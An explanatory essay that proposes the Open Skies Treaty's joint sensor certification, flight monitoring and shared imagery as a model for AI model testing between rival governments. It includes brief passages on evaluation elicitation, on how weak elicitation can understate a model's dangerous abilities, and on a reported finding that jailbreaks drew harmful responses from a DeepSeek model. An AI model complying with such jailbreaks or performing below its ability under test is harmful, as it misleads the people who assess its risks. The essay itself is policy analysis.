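# Jointly certified sensors and shared data under the Open Skies Treaty as a model for AI testing

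## What was the Open Skies Treaty, and how do governments test AI?

The Treaty on Open Skies is an arms-control agreement that lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. Twenty-five states, among them the United States, Russia and their former Cold War allies, signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it took effect on 1 January 2002. The treaty is meant to build confidence rather than limit weapons, because a government that can see its neighbours' armed forces for itself has less reason to assume the worst about them. Members jointly inspected each other's cameras before they could be used, sent observers on each other's flights, and could all obtain the photographs.

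Governments now struggle to believe each other's claims about artificial intelligence, much as the treaty's members struggled to believe each other's claims about troops and tanks. Suppose a government announces that it has tested its country's newest AI model and found that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. A rival government has no good reason to believe this. It did not choose the test, did not see it run and cannot look at the results. It also knows that the other side gains from a reassuring answer whether or not the answer is true. Nor can it easily repeat the test, since many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers. Could the methods that made aerial photographs believable between former enemies do the same for AI test results?

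### From Eisenhower's offer to a treaty

In 1955, almost four decades before the treaty, President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's military sites from the air. He wanted to lift the fear of surprise attack and give both sides a way to check later disarmament agreements, according to Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) in *Open Skies*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused because he thought the Americans would use the flights for spying, according to Clear and Block (1999) in *The Treaty on Open Skies*, a US Defense Department history.

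His suspicion had some basis. Eisenhower had approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, the year before he made the offer. American pilots flew it over the Soviet Union without permission from July 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Reconnaissance satellites then took over the work, and each superpower watched the other with its own instruments and kept its own pictures.

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal on 12 May 1989, in a speech at Texas A&M University. His version, too, covered only the two superpowers at first. Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, and its foreign minister, Joe Clark, persuaded him to open it to both alliances. Clear and Block write that the revival was partly tactical. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had been making a series of arms-control proposals, and the Bush administration wanted to recover the initiative. It also wanted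 to know whether Gorbachev's policy of openness, *glasnost*, was genuine, and asking him to let in foreign military aircraft was a fair test.

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact met in Ottawa in February 1990 and hoped to finish the treaty within three months. The Gulf War delayed them, as did disagreements about how sharp the cameras could be, whose aircraft should fly and who should receive the pictures. They finished after two years, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved.

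According to Clear and Block, 25 states signed the treaty in Helsinki. These were all sixteen NATO members of the day, along with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Georgia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 24 signatories in its *Fact Sheet* (2017). Kyrgyzstan signed later in 1992 but had not ratified when Dunay and colleagues wrote. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine did not ratify until 2000 and 2001, which delayed the treaty's entry into force. The signatories carried out nearly 400 trial flights while they waited. Finland, Sweden, Latvia and others joined afterwards, and the treaty had 34 members in June 2021, although the United States had left in November 2020 and Russia had announced that it would leave too.

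### What the members gained

Under the text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), each State Party (member) has the right to conduct observation flights and the duty to accept them. The state that conducts a flight is the observing Party, and the state it flies over is the observed Party. Any two members may make the same number of flights over each other each year, and no member may make more flights in total than it must accept. Larger states must accept more flights. At the start, Russia and Belarus, counted together, had to accept 31 a year and Germany four.

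An observing Party may ask to see any point on the other's territory, and the other cannot refuse on national security grounds. Clear and Block note that this right extended even to the airspace over the White House. In exchange, the treaty limits the sensors, which must be good enough to identify major weapon systems but no better.

States wanted the treaty in 1992, even though satellites already existed, partly because aircraft can fly below cloud and a satellite's fixed orbit makes its visits predictable. The stronger reason was political. Canada and the smaller European states knew that the superpowers were photographing them from orbit. They could not prevent it, and most could not do the same. Open Skies gave them an independent means of looking. Dunay and colleagues also emphasize this, noting that the imagery is open to every State Party, large or small, so no member has a monopoly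 on the information. A picture from a secret satellite also has a weakness as evidence, because a government that shows it to others is asking them to trust its source.

The treaty relies on certification and on the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC) in Vienna. Certification is a joint examination that an aircraft type and its sensors must pass before anyone may use them for treaty flights. Sixteen States Parties had put aircraft through it by August 2002, when flights under the treaty began. In the OSCC, delegates of all the members settle technical rules and disputes by consensus.

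### What an AI evaluation measures

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, scored by a fixed rule. For example, testers might set up a practice server with a deliberate weakness and hide a password behind it. The model passes if it reports the password. A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers would write a scaffold, a program that sends the model's commands to the server, returns the server's output to the model and stops after 30 commands. If the model reports the password in four of twenty runs, its score is 20%.

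The evaluation harness is everything in this test except the model: the task, the prompt, the scaffold and its tools, the limits on time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the software environment and the scoring rule. Changing any of these can change the score of the same model. If the testers allow 300 commands, add a program that scans the server for openings and tell the model to plan before it acts, the model might find the password in 14 of 20 runs, a score of 70%.

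Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. They rewrite prompts, build better tools, allow more attempts and sometimes give the model extra training. A test with weak elicitation gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the score alone doesn't show how weak the elicitation was.

Between rivals, then, a test score on its own is of very little use. Without falsifying anything, a government can put little effort into elicitation to make its own model look harmless, or a lot of effort to make a rival's model look dangerous. US government research has found, for instance, that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepts malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models do. Standard jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, against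 8% for comparable American systems. These figures may well be right, but a Chinese official would still want to know which jailbreaks the testers used, how hard they tried them on the American models, and who decided what counted as harmful. China could at least run its own test, because DeepSeek lets anyone download the model, but it could not do the same with an American model whose developer keeps it on private servers.

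AI testing also poses a difficulty that has no close counterpart in aerial photography. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a weapons inspector can often check whether a banned substance is present, whereas an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Testers make part of that judgement before the test begins, when they choose the harness's tasks and pass mark.

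### Who does the testing

Several governments have set up national AI testing bodies, public institutes that evaluate AI models, usually with the cooperation of the companies that make them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

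These bodies are small. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts CAISSI's annual budget at $15 million and the British institute's at almost $90 million; the Associated Press gives $10 million for CAISSI. Lee and Hedlin write that China has no single counterpart. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires safety tests, but several ministries and commissions share the oversight of AI. Each side of an Open Skies flight had an obvious responsible body, usually a military unit, but it is less obvious who in Beijing would sign for an AI test.

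The testing bodies compare methods and have run some test exercises together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members in 2024 were the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China and Russia were not among them, so the Network began with states that mostly trusted one another already.

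Several of the bodies also serve national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The same year, the Commerce Department told the American centre to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems as well as domestic ones. The newsletter writer carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, describes the present American programme as a version of the older safety testing that the administration is rebuilding "under national security pressure". In October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. That month President Trump also put his Director of National Intelligence in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

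Americans also worry about the centre's independence. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story published in La Nación, two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The centre had by then stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

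The security mission gives a rival state two reasons to distrust the tester. The tester may skew the results, and even an honest tester may learn too much, because probing a foreign model for weaknesses reveals where they are. The second concern is the same one Khrushchev raised about aerial inspection in 1955, and better science on the tester's part does not answer it.

The US and China have begun to talk about testing AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 10 November 2026 that a new dialogue with China would "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would fall well short of accepting each other's test results. Ten days later Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details,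 according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer networks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times.

### The idea, and who has come near it

Under the Open Skies model, rival states do not need to rely on the tester's honesty if they have certified the instrument together, watched it in use and hold the data. For AI, the instrument would be the evaluation harness. Foreign monitors would watch the test, and every party could obtain the results, regardless of who ran it.

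Searches in late 2026 found no detailed proposal to model AI testing on the treaty, though one may exist. The full comparison is an inference from the treaty's record and from what testers know about evaluations. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop proceedings, does cite the treaty as an example of verification outside the United Nations, in a passage that goes on to discuss restrictions on computer hardware. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) uses a different Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

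Other writers have proposed individual parts of the scheme. Scher and Thiergart (2024) come closest to a certified instrument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they consider having countries evaluate each other's models while running only code that both sides have approved. They also think that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for foreign witnesses, with American and Chinese inspectors placed inside AI laboratories, but to police a slowdown in development rather than to watch tests. The press article *MAD problem* raises the possibility that Trump and Xi could agree to develop common safety tests and share the results. It adds that checking such an agreement would probably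 require invasive means, and that such cooperation seems a long way off.

Some authors would aim lower. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) recommends modest goals, which it calls "AI safety in parallel". The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) suggests starting with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and warns that where trust is low each side will be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a practical obstacle that would remain even with goodwill, because in both governments the people who know how to test models are often not the people with authority.

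Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs a new inspectorate of its own, modelled on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. They base this partly on who carried out inspections in the 99 compliance mechanisms they analysed from 33 arms-control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with many members, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. They reason that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

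Open Skies partly answers the first of these reasons. It grew to more than thirty members without an inspectorate, and the members kept the flights in order with quotas that they reviewed every year. The second reason is harder to answer, because the treaty has no neutral author for its findings. Every member can get the photographs, and each government draws its own conclusions. That works because a photograph keeps most of what the camera recorded, so analysts in Warsaw and Moscow can disagree about the same picture. A score of 20% keeps almost nothing of the test behind it, so a rival would need the full record of every run to argue about it in the same way, including each command the model tried and each reply it received.

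## How did rival states certify a camera together?

Analysts in Warsaw and Moscow could argue over the same photograph because both governments had already accepted the camera that took it. Governments worried that foreign aircraft overhead might record more detail than the treaty allowed. The treaty also let a host insist that visitors fly in its own aircraft, and the visitors then worried that the host's camera might record too little. The members therefore agreed on a resolution limit for each kind of sensor and tested every type of aircraft in one another's presence before its first treaty flight.

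### What a sensor was allowed to see

Article IV of the treaty, in the text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, permits four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each. Ground resolution is the smallest detail a sensor can separate on the ground. It may be no finer than 30 cm for film and video cameras, 50 cm for infrared line scanners, and 3 m for side-looking radar. Infrared scanners record heat and work at night, while radar also works through cloud. An aircraft may carry one panoramic camera, which sweeps from side to side, and three framing cameras, which take single pictures straight down and out to each side.

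Every sensor also had to be one that all the States Parties could buy. This prevented members from using secret military cameras on treaty flights and let any member buy the same equipment as another. The rule probably made inspections easier too, since a state has little reason to hide the inside of a camera that its rivals can buy.

Dunay and colleagues describe how the limits came from a bargain between sides with unequal technology. In a draft of May 1990, the Western states listed eleven kinds of sensor, including devices for sampling the air and measuring magnetic fields. The Soviet Union would accept only optical cameras and a radar with a resolution of 10 m. In August 1990 the American and Soviet foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that the aircraft should be able to observe in all weathers. But the negotiators settled on a 3 m radar, which is too coarse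 to detect single vehicles reliably, so observers relied mainly on film cameras. The treaty included the infrared scanners that Western states wanted because winter daylight in the far north is short and faint. Western states also wanted "electro-optical" sensors, the broad class that includes digital cameras, but Russia lagged in that technology and objected, and the negotiators allowed only video cameras, as a separate class.

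A common limit on sharpness made the inequality matter less. A rich member could build a better camera, but had to fly it high enough that its pictures were no sharper than anyone else's. Defense One's *Why Open Skies Is An Old Fashioned Treaty Worth Keeping* (2019) quotes Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote *Eyes in the Sky*, calling the resolution limit the treaty's "most vital limitation". Nathan Crawford, whose company was helping the US Air Force digitise its Open Skies pictures, told the magazine that the treaty keeps technical innovation from giving one country a greater advantage. Better cameras could still cover more ground, because at the same angle of view a camera that reaches 30 cm resolution from 5,000 m photographs a strip five times as wide as one that reaches it from 1,000 m.

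S. P. Simmons's paper for the US Air Force, *When better resolution is not good the treaty on open skies* (1996), describes how the limit made engineers work towards a set resolution instead of the best one their equipment could reach. Some crews fitted filters that blurred the picture. Ten NATO states shared one set of sensors, carried in a pod under the wing of a transport aircraft. Their panoramic camera could not go below 3,810 m without a filter. With one, it could fly at 786 m, low enough to get under many clouds, but it photographed a strip only 4.3 km wide, compared with at least 20.9 km without the filter.

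The members set a minimum as well as a maximum standard for sensors on the host's own aircraft. A host that supplied the aircraft had a motive to fit a poor camera, so Article IV required it to provide sensors that reached the treaty's limits. The OSCC, the treaty's commission in Vienna, set out the camera requirements in its Decision Four, printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen*, 2002). The host's aircraft needed a panoramic camera that achieved 30 cm resolution from at least 8,000 m, to cover wide areas on clear days, and three framing cameras that achieved the same resolution from somewhere between 1,000 and 2,600 m, for days with low cloud. Hosts had until January 2006 to comply.

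### Seven days with a foreign aircraft

Annex D of the treaty describes how a member proved that its aircraft met these limits. Only one aircraft of each type had to go through the procedure, as long as the others carried an identical set of sensors.

The certifying state announced the certification to every other member at least 60 days ahead, naming the place, a period of seven days, and the model and arrangement of each sensor. The others had ten days to say whether they would attend. The OSCC decided how many people could attend. Unless the members agreed otherwise, the total could not exceed 40, with at most four from any one state. At least 14 days before the start, the certifying state sent the participants a technical file that described every part of each sensor and explained how to operate it. In the photographs, the sensor had to fill at least 80% of the frame.

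When the visitors arrived, their hosts gave them a second set of documents before anyone examined the aircraft. For a film camera, these included a curve showing how well the lens reproduced fine detail, the specifications of the film and of the machines that would develop it, and results from the certifying state's own test flights, with the resolution at each height. The visitors therefore had a specific claim to check when they examined the aircraft.

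The ground examination could last up to three periods of eight hours. The hosts had to give access to the entire aircraft, open compartments and remove panels as far as the visitors needed to examine a sensor, and supply the power to run it. The visitors could take measurements, make sketches and recordings, and take these records home without showing them to anyone. To protect the hosts, escorts accompanied the visitors, both sides counted every item of equipment on and off the aircraft, and nobody could damage the aircraft or alter its wiring or structure.

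The aircraft then flew over calibration targets, which for cameras are ground panels of black and white bars of known width. The certifying state supplied the targets, but it had to give the other members a diagram of them and provide the instruments visitors needed to check them on the spot. The visitors rode in the aircraft and watched the crew operate the sensors. After landing, they could watch the hosts unseal the film cassette and follow the negative through storage and development, so the hosts could not have substituted a different film out of their sight.

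All the participants then examined the results together and wrote a single report. It recorded whether the aircraft was of the declared type, whether its sensors were permitted types and within the limits, whether the technical file was accurate, and whether the covers that blocked the sensors outside observation flights were properly fitted. It also gave the lowest height at which a crew was allowed to use each camera.

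If the states attending a certification could not agree on the report, nobody could use the aircraft for treaty flights until they had settled the matter. Any attending state could therefore hold up an aircraft, as the United States did with a Russian one in 2018. A state that stayed away could not reject the report's conclusions afterwards, so members who distrusted an aircraft had good reason to send someone. If no other state came, the certifying state carried out the certification flight and wrote the report by itself.

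The cost also fell mostly on the state that wanted the aircraft approved. Under Decision One, which Tractatenblad also prints, that state paid for the certification and one valid test flight. Visitors paid for their own travel and up to 75 European currency units (the forerunner of the euro) a day each for food and lodging. Visitors who wanted extra flights had to pay for them.

### How low may the camera fly?

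The same camera captures finer detail from 1,000 m than from 3,000 m, so the members converted the 30 cm resolution limit into a minimum operating height for each camera, called Hmin. Below Hmin, the camera would capture detail finer than 30 cm.

When the negotiators signed the treaty in March 1992, they had not agreed on how to measure a sensor's resolution, partly because they feared that a sensor might capture finer detail than its stated resolution. They left the method to the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC) and gave it until 30 June. The OSCC adopted the method, Decision Three, on 29 June.

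The camera photographed a calibration target from an aircraft flying at a known height. Dunay and colleagues describe the German target, which technicians painted on folding aluminium sheets. It had 19 pairs of black bars on a white background, ranging in width from 50 cm to 6.25 cm, with each pair about 11% narrower than the one before. Analysts looked at the backlit negative through a magnifier and picked the narrowest pair whose two bars they could still tell apart. The width of one of those bars was the camera's resolution at that height.

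This rule made the treaty's cameras less sharp than many participants had expected. Photographic engineers usually count a black bar and the white gap beside it together, so they would call Decision Three's 30 cm resolution 60 cm. Dunay and colleagues attribute the surprise to the OSCC, although an appendix to the treaty already equates resolution with the width of the smallest distinguishable bar. At this resolution an analyst can still detect a vehicle and usually tell whether it is a car, a truck or a tank.

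Inspectors had to judge by eye which was the last pair of bars that still looked separate, and their states had opposed interests in the answer. The certifying state gained from a coarse reading, which let its aircraft fly lower, while a state that expected the aircraft overhead gained from a fine one. So ten inspectors from different countries each gave a reading, and the group discarded the highest and lowest and averaged the other eight to get the result.

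A hypothetical example shows how much protection this gave. Suppose eight honest inspectors read 28.1 cm, and two others agree beforehand to claim 22.3 cm, two steps finer on the German target. The group discards one false reading and one honest one. The remaining false reading lowers the average only to about 27.4 cm, which would raise the minimum height by less than 3%. If only one inspector lied, the false reading would be discarded and the average would not change.

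The analysts also had to correct for contrast. Haze makes black bars on a white background harder to tell apart, so a camera tested on a hazy day looks worse than it is. Decision Three therefore set a standard contrast, and the analysts adjusted each result to it. The standard was a modulation of 0.4. Modulation is (C − 1)/(C + 1), where C is how many times brighter the white is than the black, so 0.4 corresponds to a brightness ratio of about 2.3 to 1. To find the actual modulation, technicians exposed a strip of the film to 21 known shades before the flight and used it to convert the darkness of the negative into brightness.

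The aircraft made at least five passes over the target, and the formula averages them:

Hmin = average over all passes of [ H × (30 / L) × (0.4 / K)^0.45 ]

H is the height of the aircraft in metres when it photographed the target, L is the resolution in centimetres the analysts read from the picture, and K is the contrast they measured in the picture. The exponent 0.45 came from laboratory tests on several camera lenses and makes the correction milder than a simple proportion would be.

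If a camera flying at 2,000 m resolves 28 cm at exactly the agreed contrast, its resolution is slightly finer than the 30 cm limit. The contrast term is 1, so the camera has to climb by 143 m, to about 2,143 m (2,000 × 30/28).

Now suppose that haze had cut the contrast to 0.3 and the camera still resolved 28 cm. It would resolve finer detail at the standard contrast of 0.4, so it must fly even higher. The correction is (0.4/0.3)^0.45, or about 1.14, and Hmin rises to about 2,439 m. If the contrast had been 0.5, the bars would have been easier to separate than at the standard contrast, and Hmin would fall to about 1,938 m.

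The choice of 0.4 therefore mattered a good deal. The treaty had left the OSCC free to choose any value from 0.23 to 0.6, and under the existing formula the same camera would have had to fly about 54% higher at 0.6 than at 0.23. The value shifted the balance between states that wanted to see and states that wanted to limit what others saw, and delegates had to agree on it before anyone could certify a camera.

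Dunay and colleagues cite a 1994 conference paper in which D. G. Armstrong pointed out that the formula might not fully capture how the clarity of the air affects resolution. They also cite Simmons, who later evaluated the formula and found that it worked well for American cameras in clear weather. Another source of error was that crews judged their height from air pressure, which is never exact. The members allowed for these errors by accepting an actual resolution from 25 to 35 cm.

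The test pattern for infrared scanners consisted of warm and cold bars, each 50 cm wide, that differed in temperature by three degrees. Radar resolution does not depend on height, so the inspectors certified the resolution itself instead of a minimum height. Under Decision Seven, the aircraft flew past nine metal corner reflectors, which send a radar pulse straight back, and analysts measured how far each bright point had spread in the image. Denmark, Russia and Canada had tried out three very different radars over special targets in Hungary in October and November 1992, and the OSCC adopted the method on 10 December.

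### Rehearsals

The members practised certification in the years before the treaty took effect. In the most thorough early rehearsal, held at Köln-Wahn airfield from 16 to 22 June 1997, the German government put its own aircraft through a trial certification under the full treaty rules. More people wanted to attend than the organisers could accept, so they selected 40 observers from 20 countries.

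The Germans split the observers into three groups, which travelled daily between the aircraft, the photographic laboratory and the calibration target about 80 km away. On two days the aircraft circled over the target for about five hours. At the target, observers measured the brightness of the panels with a hand-held meter. At the laboratory, they watched technicians develop the film overnight, and then the observers read the negatives themselves. The Germans had sent out the technical papers in English and Russian four weeks earlier, which helped.

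Each combination of camera, film and filter on an aircraft needs its own minimum permitted height, or Hmin. The German team presented 24 combinations, and all of them passed. The Germans had chosen which combinations to submit and had already tested them, so a failure would have been a surprise. As a rehearsal, the event showed that 40 foreign observers could follow every stage of the measurement without stopping it. Three months later the aircraft crashed, and Germany did not replace it.

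A larger exercise at Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, from 30 July to 13 August 2001 revealed a more serious problem. Aircraft from Canada, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine and Britain made repeated passes over two calibration targets, one German and one French. By then the OSCC had simplified the procedure so that a state could submit heights it had calculated beforehand, and the visitors would check them. For each sensor arrangement, the aircraft made five passes at the expected Hmin. The Hungarian and Ukrainian aircraft also had to fly at 85% and 115% of that height, which would correspond to ground resolutions of about 25.5 and 34.5 cm, near the limits of the tolerated range.

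Every arrangement met expectations, but the German and French targets gave values of Hmin that differed by 20%. Dunay and colleagues attributed this to the different spacing of the bars, which is plausible given the size of the steps between them. On the German target, the consecutive bars nearest the limit were about 31.5, 28.1 and 25.0 cm wide. For a camera at 2,000 m, a reading of 28.1 cm gives a minimum height of 2,135 m and a reading of 25.0 cm gives 2,400 m. One step on the target therefore changes Hmin by 12%, and a target with different bar widths will give a different reading for the same camera.

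A 20% gap is large in this setting. If one target showed that a camera could fly at 2,000 m and the other showed that it had to fly at 2,400 m, then by the second target's measure the camera would resolve 25 cm from 2,000 m. That would be at the edge of the tolerated range, leaving no margin for error from the weather or the altimeter. Neither target was designed to mislead, and both met the treaty's specification, which required only that the widths change in steps small enough for accurate measurement.

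Dunay and colleagues recommended that members agree on a single type of target. In December 2001 the OSCC gave each state the right to identify the target it would use for its certification, which told visitors what to expect but did not by itself standardize the targets. The exercise also showed that some states' film laboratories might fall short of the OSCC's detailed technical guidance. Dunay and colleagues thought the members were used to cooperating closely enough to deal with such problems. They were probably right at the time, since the visitors at Fürstenfeldbruck included people who had been flying together for years.

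### The first certifications under the treaty

Once the treaty was in force, the OSCC set aside the first seven months of 2002 for certification. The members inspected seven aircraft types or sensor systems at four events, and all passed. These covered sixteen states because ten of them, the "Pod Group", shared a sensor pod (Belgium, Canada, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Spain). The OSCC had agreed that one Hercules transport aircraft with its pod could represent the Hercules aircraft of all ten, as long as the group did extra testing beforehand and provided information about the other aircraft.

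The heights that Dunay and colleagues list from these events vary widely. Where they give a range, the aircraft had several combinations of lens, film and filter, and the range runs from the lowest Hmin to the highest.

| Event in 2002 | State and aircraft | Downward-pointing framing camera | Panoramic camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordholz, Germany, April | Hungary, An-26 | 1,972–2,993 m | none |
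| Nordholz, Germany, April | Ukraine, An-30 | 1,073–2,993 m | none |
| Nordholz, Germany, April | Russia and Belarus, An-30 | 1,210–3,103 m | none |
| Wright-Patterson, United States, May | United States, OC-135 | 1,456–2,104 m | 4,698–11,101 m |
| Orléans, France, June | Pod Group, C-130 | 1,210–1,950 m | 3,810–5,050 m |
| Brize Norton, Britain, July | Britain, Andover | none | 854 m |
| Brize Norton, Britain, July | Bulgaria, An-30 | 2,950–3,150 m | 1,200 m |

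The treaty held both sides' images to the same resolution, but their equipment still differed. The American panoramic camera could deliver the full 30 cm resolution from above 11,000 m, while the Russian aircraft had no panoramic camera.

The OSCC decided it could relax the original limit of 40 experts. Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights* reports that 64 experts from 22 countries attended a later Russian certification at Kubinka and Maikop. They examined the aircraft on the ground, tested the cameras over several flights and studied how the crew processed the data.

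### Doubts after certification

A certificate showed only that one aircraft had met the limits in one week, not that a sister aircraft carried the same lenses or that nobody had changed anything since. The treaty required a state to give 90 days' notice before it replaced or added a sensor, and to have the new sensor certified before using it. These rules applied to the later move from film to digital cameras. Trevithick (2020) reported in *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet To Fly* that in April 2020 one of the two American aircraft was being tested with new digital cameras and would need to be certified again.

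Under paragraphs 13 and 14 of Article IV, a state that had seen an aircraft in use and doubted that its sensors matched the certified ones had to tell all the members. The aircraft's owner then had to make sure they matched, repairing or replacing them if necessary. The doubting state could also ask for a demonstration flight in connection with the aircraft's next use, and any other state that shared its concern could send people to take part. If doubts remained, the members could take the matter to the OSCC, which decided by consensus, so the owner could block a ruling against itself.

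The Parties could also run a quicker check at the start of an ordinary mission. The observed Party had to provide a calibration target near the airfield, and the side that had not supplied the aircraft could ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over it. Under Decision One, the side that asked paid for the fuel if the observation flight went ahead, and the side that supplied the aircraft paid if the result led to a cancellation. Dunay and colleagues expected few demonstration flights, since an unmodified aircraft that had passed certification should give no cause for them.

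All these checks measured only the property that the members had agreed to limit, which became a problem when cameras improved in other ways. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taking Stock of the Treaty on Open Skies* notes that Russia went through the required inspections for its digital upgrade and accepted filters and deliberately poor settings to stay within the limit. It argues that digital imagery still gave Russia a better product than anything that existed in 1992.

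## How were flights watched and images shared?

A government that had accepted another state's camera still had to worry that the crew might fly too low, switch on the sensors on the way to the airfield, or carry uncertified equipment. The state that sent the aircraft worried that the host might close off the places worth seeing or spoil the film in the laboratory. The States Parties addressed these concerns mainly by having people from both sides present at almost every step.

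### Before take-off

Suppose Norway wanted to photograph army bases in northern Russia. By 1 November, it could tell the other members how many flights it planned over Russia in each quarter of the next year. No state had to accept two observation flights at once, so members who wanted the same weeks had to agree on an order. If they could not agree, they had to draw lots under Annex H of the treaty, in the copy published by the Alva Myrdal Centre.

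Norway had to notify Russia and every other member at the same time, at least 72 hours before its team arrived. Russia had to acknowledge the notice within 24 hours. The notice named the aircraft, the airfield where Norway wanted to start and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. It also gave the names, birth dates and passport numbers of everyone who was coming. Russia could have objected to these people earlier, since each member circulated a list of up to 400 staff and the others had 30 days to reject anyone on it.

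The aircraft arrived with its sensors under covers that could be removed only from outside. Both sides checked the covers on arrival and again before the aircraft left the country, so the crew could not take pictures on the way in or out.

Up to ten Russian inspectors then had eight hours to examine the aircraft. They compared the sensors, lenses and film with the certified ones and searched for anything extra, using X-ray machines, ultrasound and a video probe that reached into closed spaces. The search mattered because the treaty banned equipment for intercepting electronic signals, and a hidden receiver could have gathered military secrets even if the cameras matched the certified ones. Norwegian escorts accompanied the inspectors. If Norway could not show that the aircraft matched its certificate, Russia could forbid the flight, which did not count against either side's quota.

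Norway revealed its route only after it had arrived, in a mission plan due at least 24 hours before take-off. The plan also gave the heights and the order of the legs. The aircraft had to fly straight between the declared points, could not circle over a site and could not cross its own path twice at the same place. It also had to stay within a maximum distance, which was 6,500 km for a flight from Vorkuta in the Russian Arctic.

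Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. According to the Government of Canada's text, it could propose changes only because of the weather, the state of the airfields or a breach of the treaty's planning rules, and the changes could not put any point of its territory out of view. If the two sides had not agreed within eight hours of Russia receiving the plan, Norway could cancel the flight without it counting against its quota, but had to explain the decision in writing to all the members.

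The right to see any point was a large concession by Moscow. Dunay and colleagues recount that Soviet negotiators first wanted to exclude areas for national security reasons, and later asked for a minimum height of 10,000 m over nuclear power stations, chemical plants and densely populated areas. The negotiators settled on the civil aviation rules for hazardous airspace, which protect aircraft and the public rather than secrets. A host that declared a hazard had to specify it and either suspend the dangerous activity or suggest another height, route or time. On trial flights, crews flew over Russian missile silos and the Space Shuttle's launch sites at Cape Canaveral. One trial flight over Frankfurt airport stopped all other traffic there for about an hour and a half, because observation flights had priority.

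Dunay and colleagues thought a day's warning of the route gave the host enough time to hide mobile equipment, although some element of surprise remained. A commander could drive tanks into a shed overnight but could do little to hide a new runway, so a single flight was better evidence about bases and factories than about vehicles. The members wanted occasional checks that would build confidence, and they accepted that a host might hide some things from them.

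### Who was on board

When the observing Party brought its own aircraft, as Norway would have done here, the observed Party could put two flight monitors and an interpreter on board. It could also add one monitor for each sensor control station, so a monitor could sit beside every sensor operator. On a flight of up to 1,500 km in an aircraft of no more than 35 tonnes, the observing Party had to accept only the two monitors and the interpreter.

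Annex G allowed monitors to study the aircraft and sensor manuals before the flight and to stay on board throughout, including during refuelling stops. In the air, they could walk around, enter the flight deck, listen to the radio and write down how the crew operated the sensors. The chief monitor, who had to be a citizen of the observed Party, could also question the crew, recommend that they return to the flight plan and talk to air traffic control.

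The observed Party's monitors could not take control of the aircraft or get in the crew's way, and the pilot alone was responsible for flying it safely. The pilot could leave the agreed route because of bad weather, a technical fault, a medical emergency or an instruction from air traffic control. If this took the aircraft below a sensor's minimum height, the observed Party could prohibit the use of that sensor. If the aircraft strayed more than 50 km from the route, the observed Party could prohibit the use of all sensors. The monitors were on board to check the aircraft's height and which sensors were running, because the observed Party could use these powers only if it knew both.

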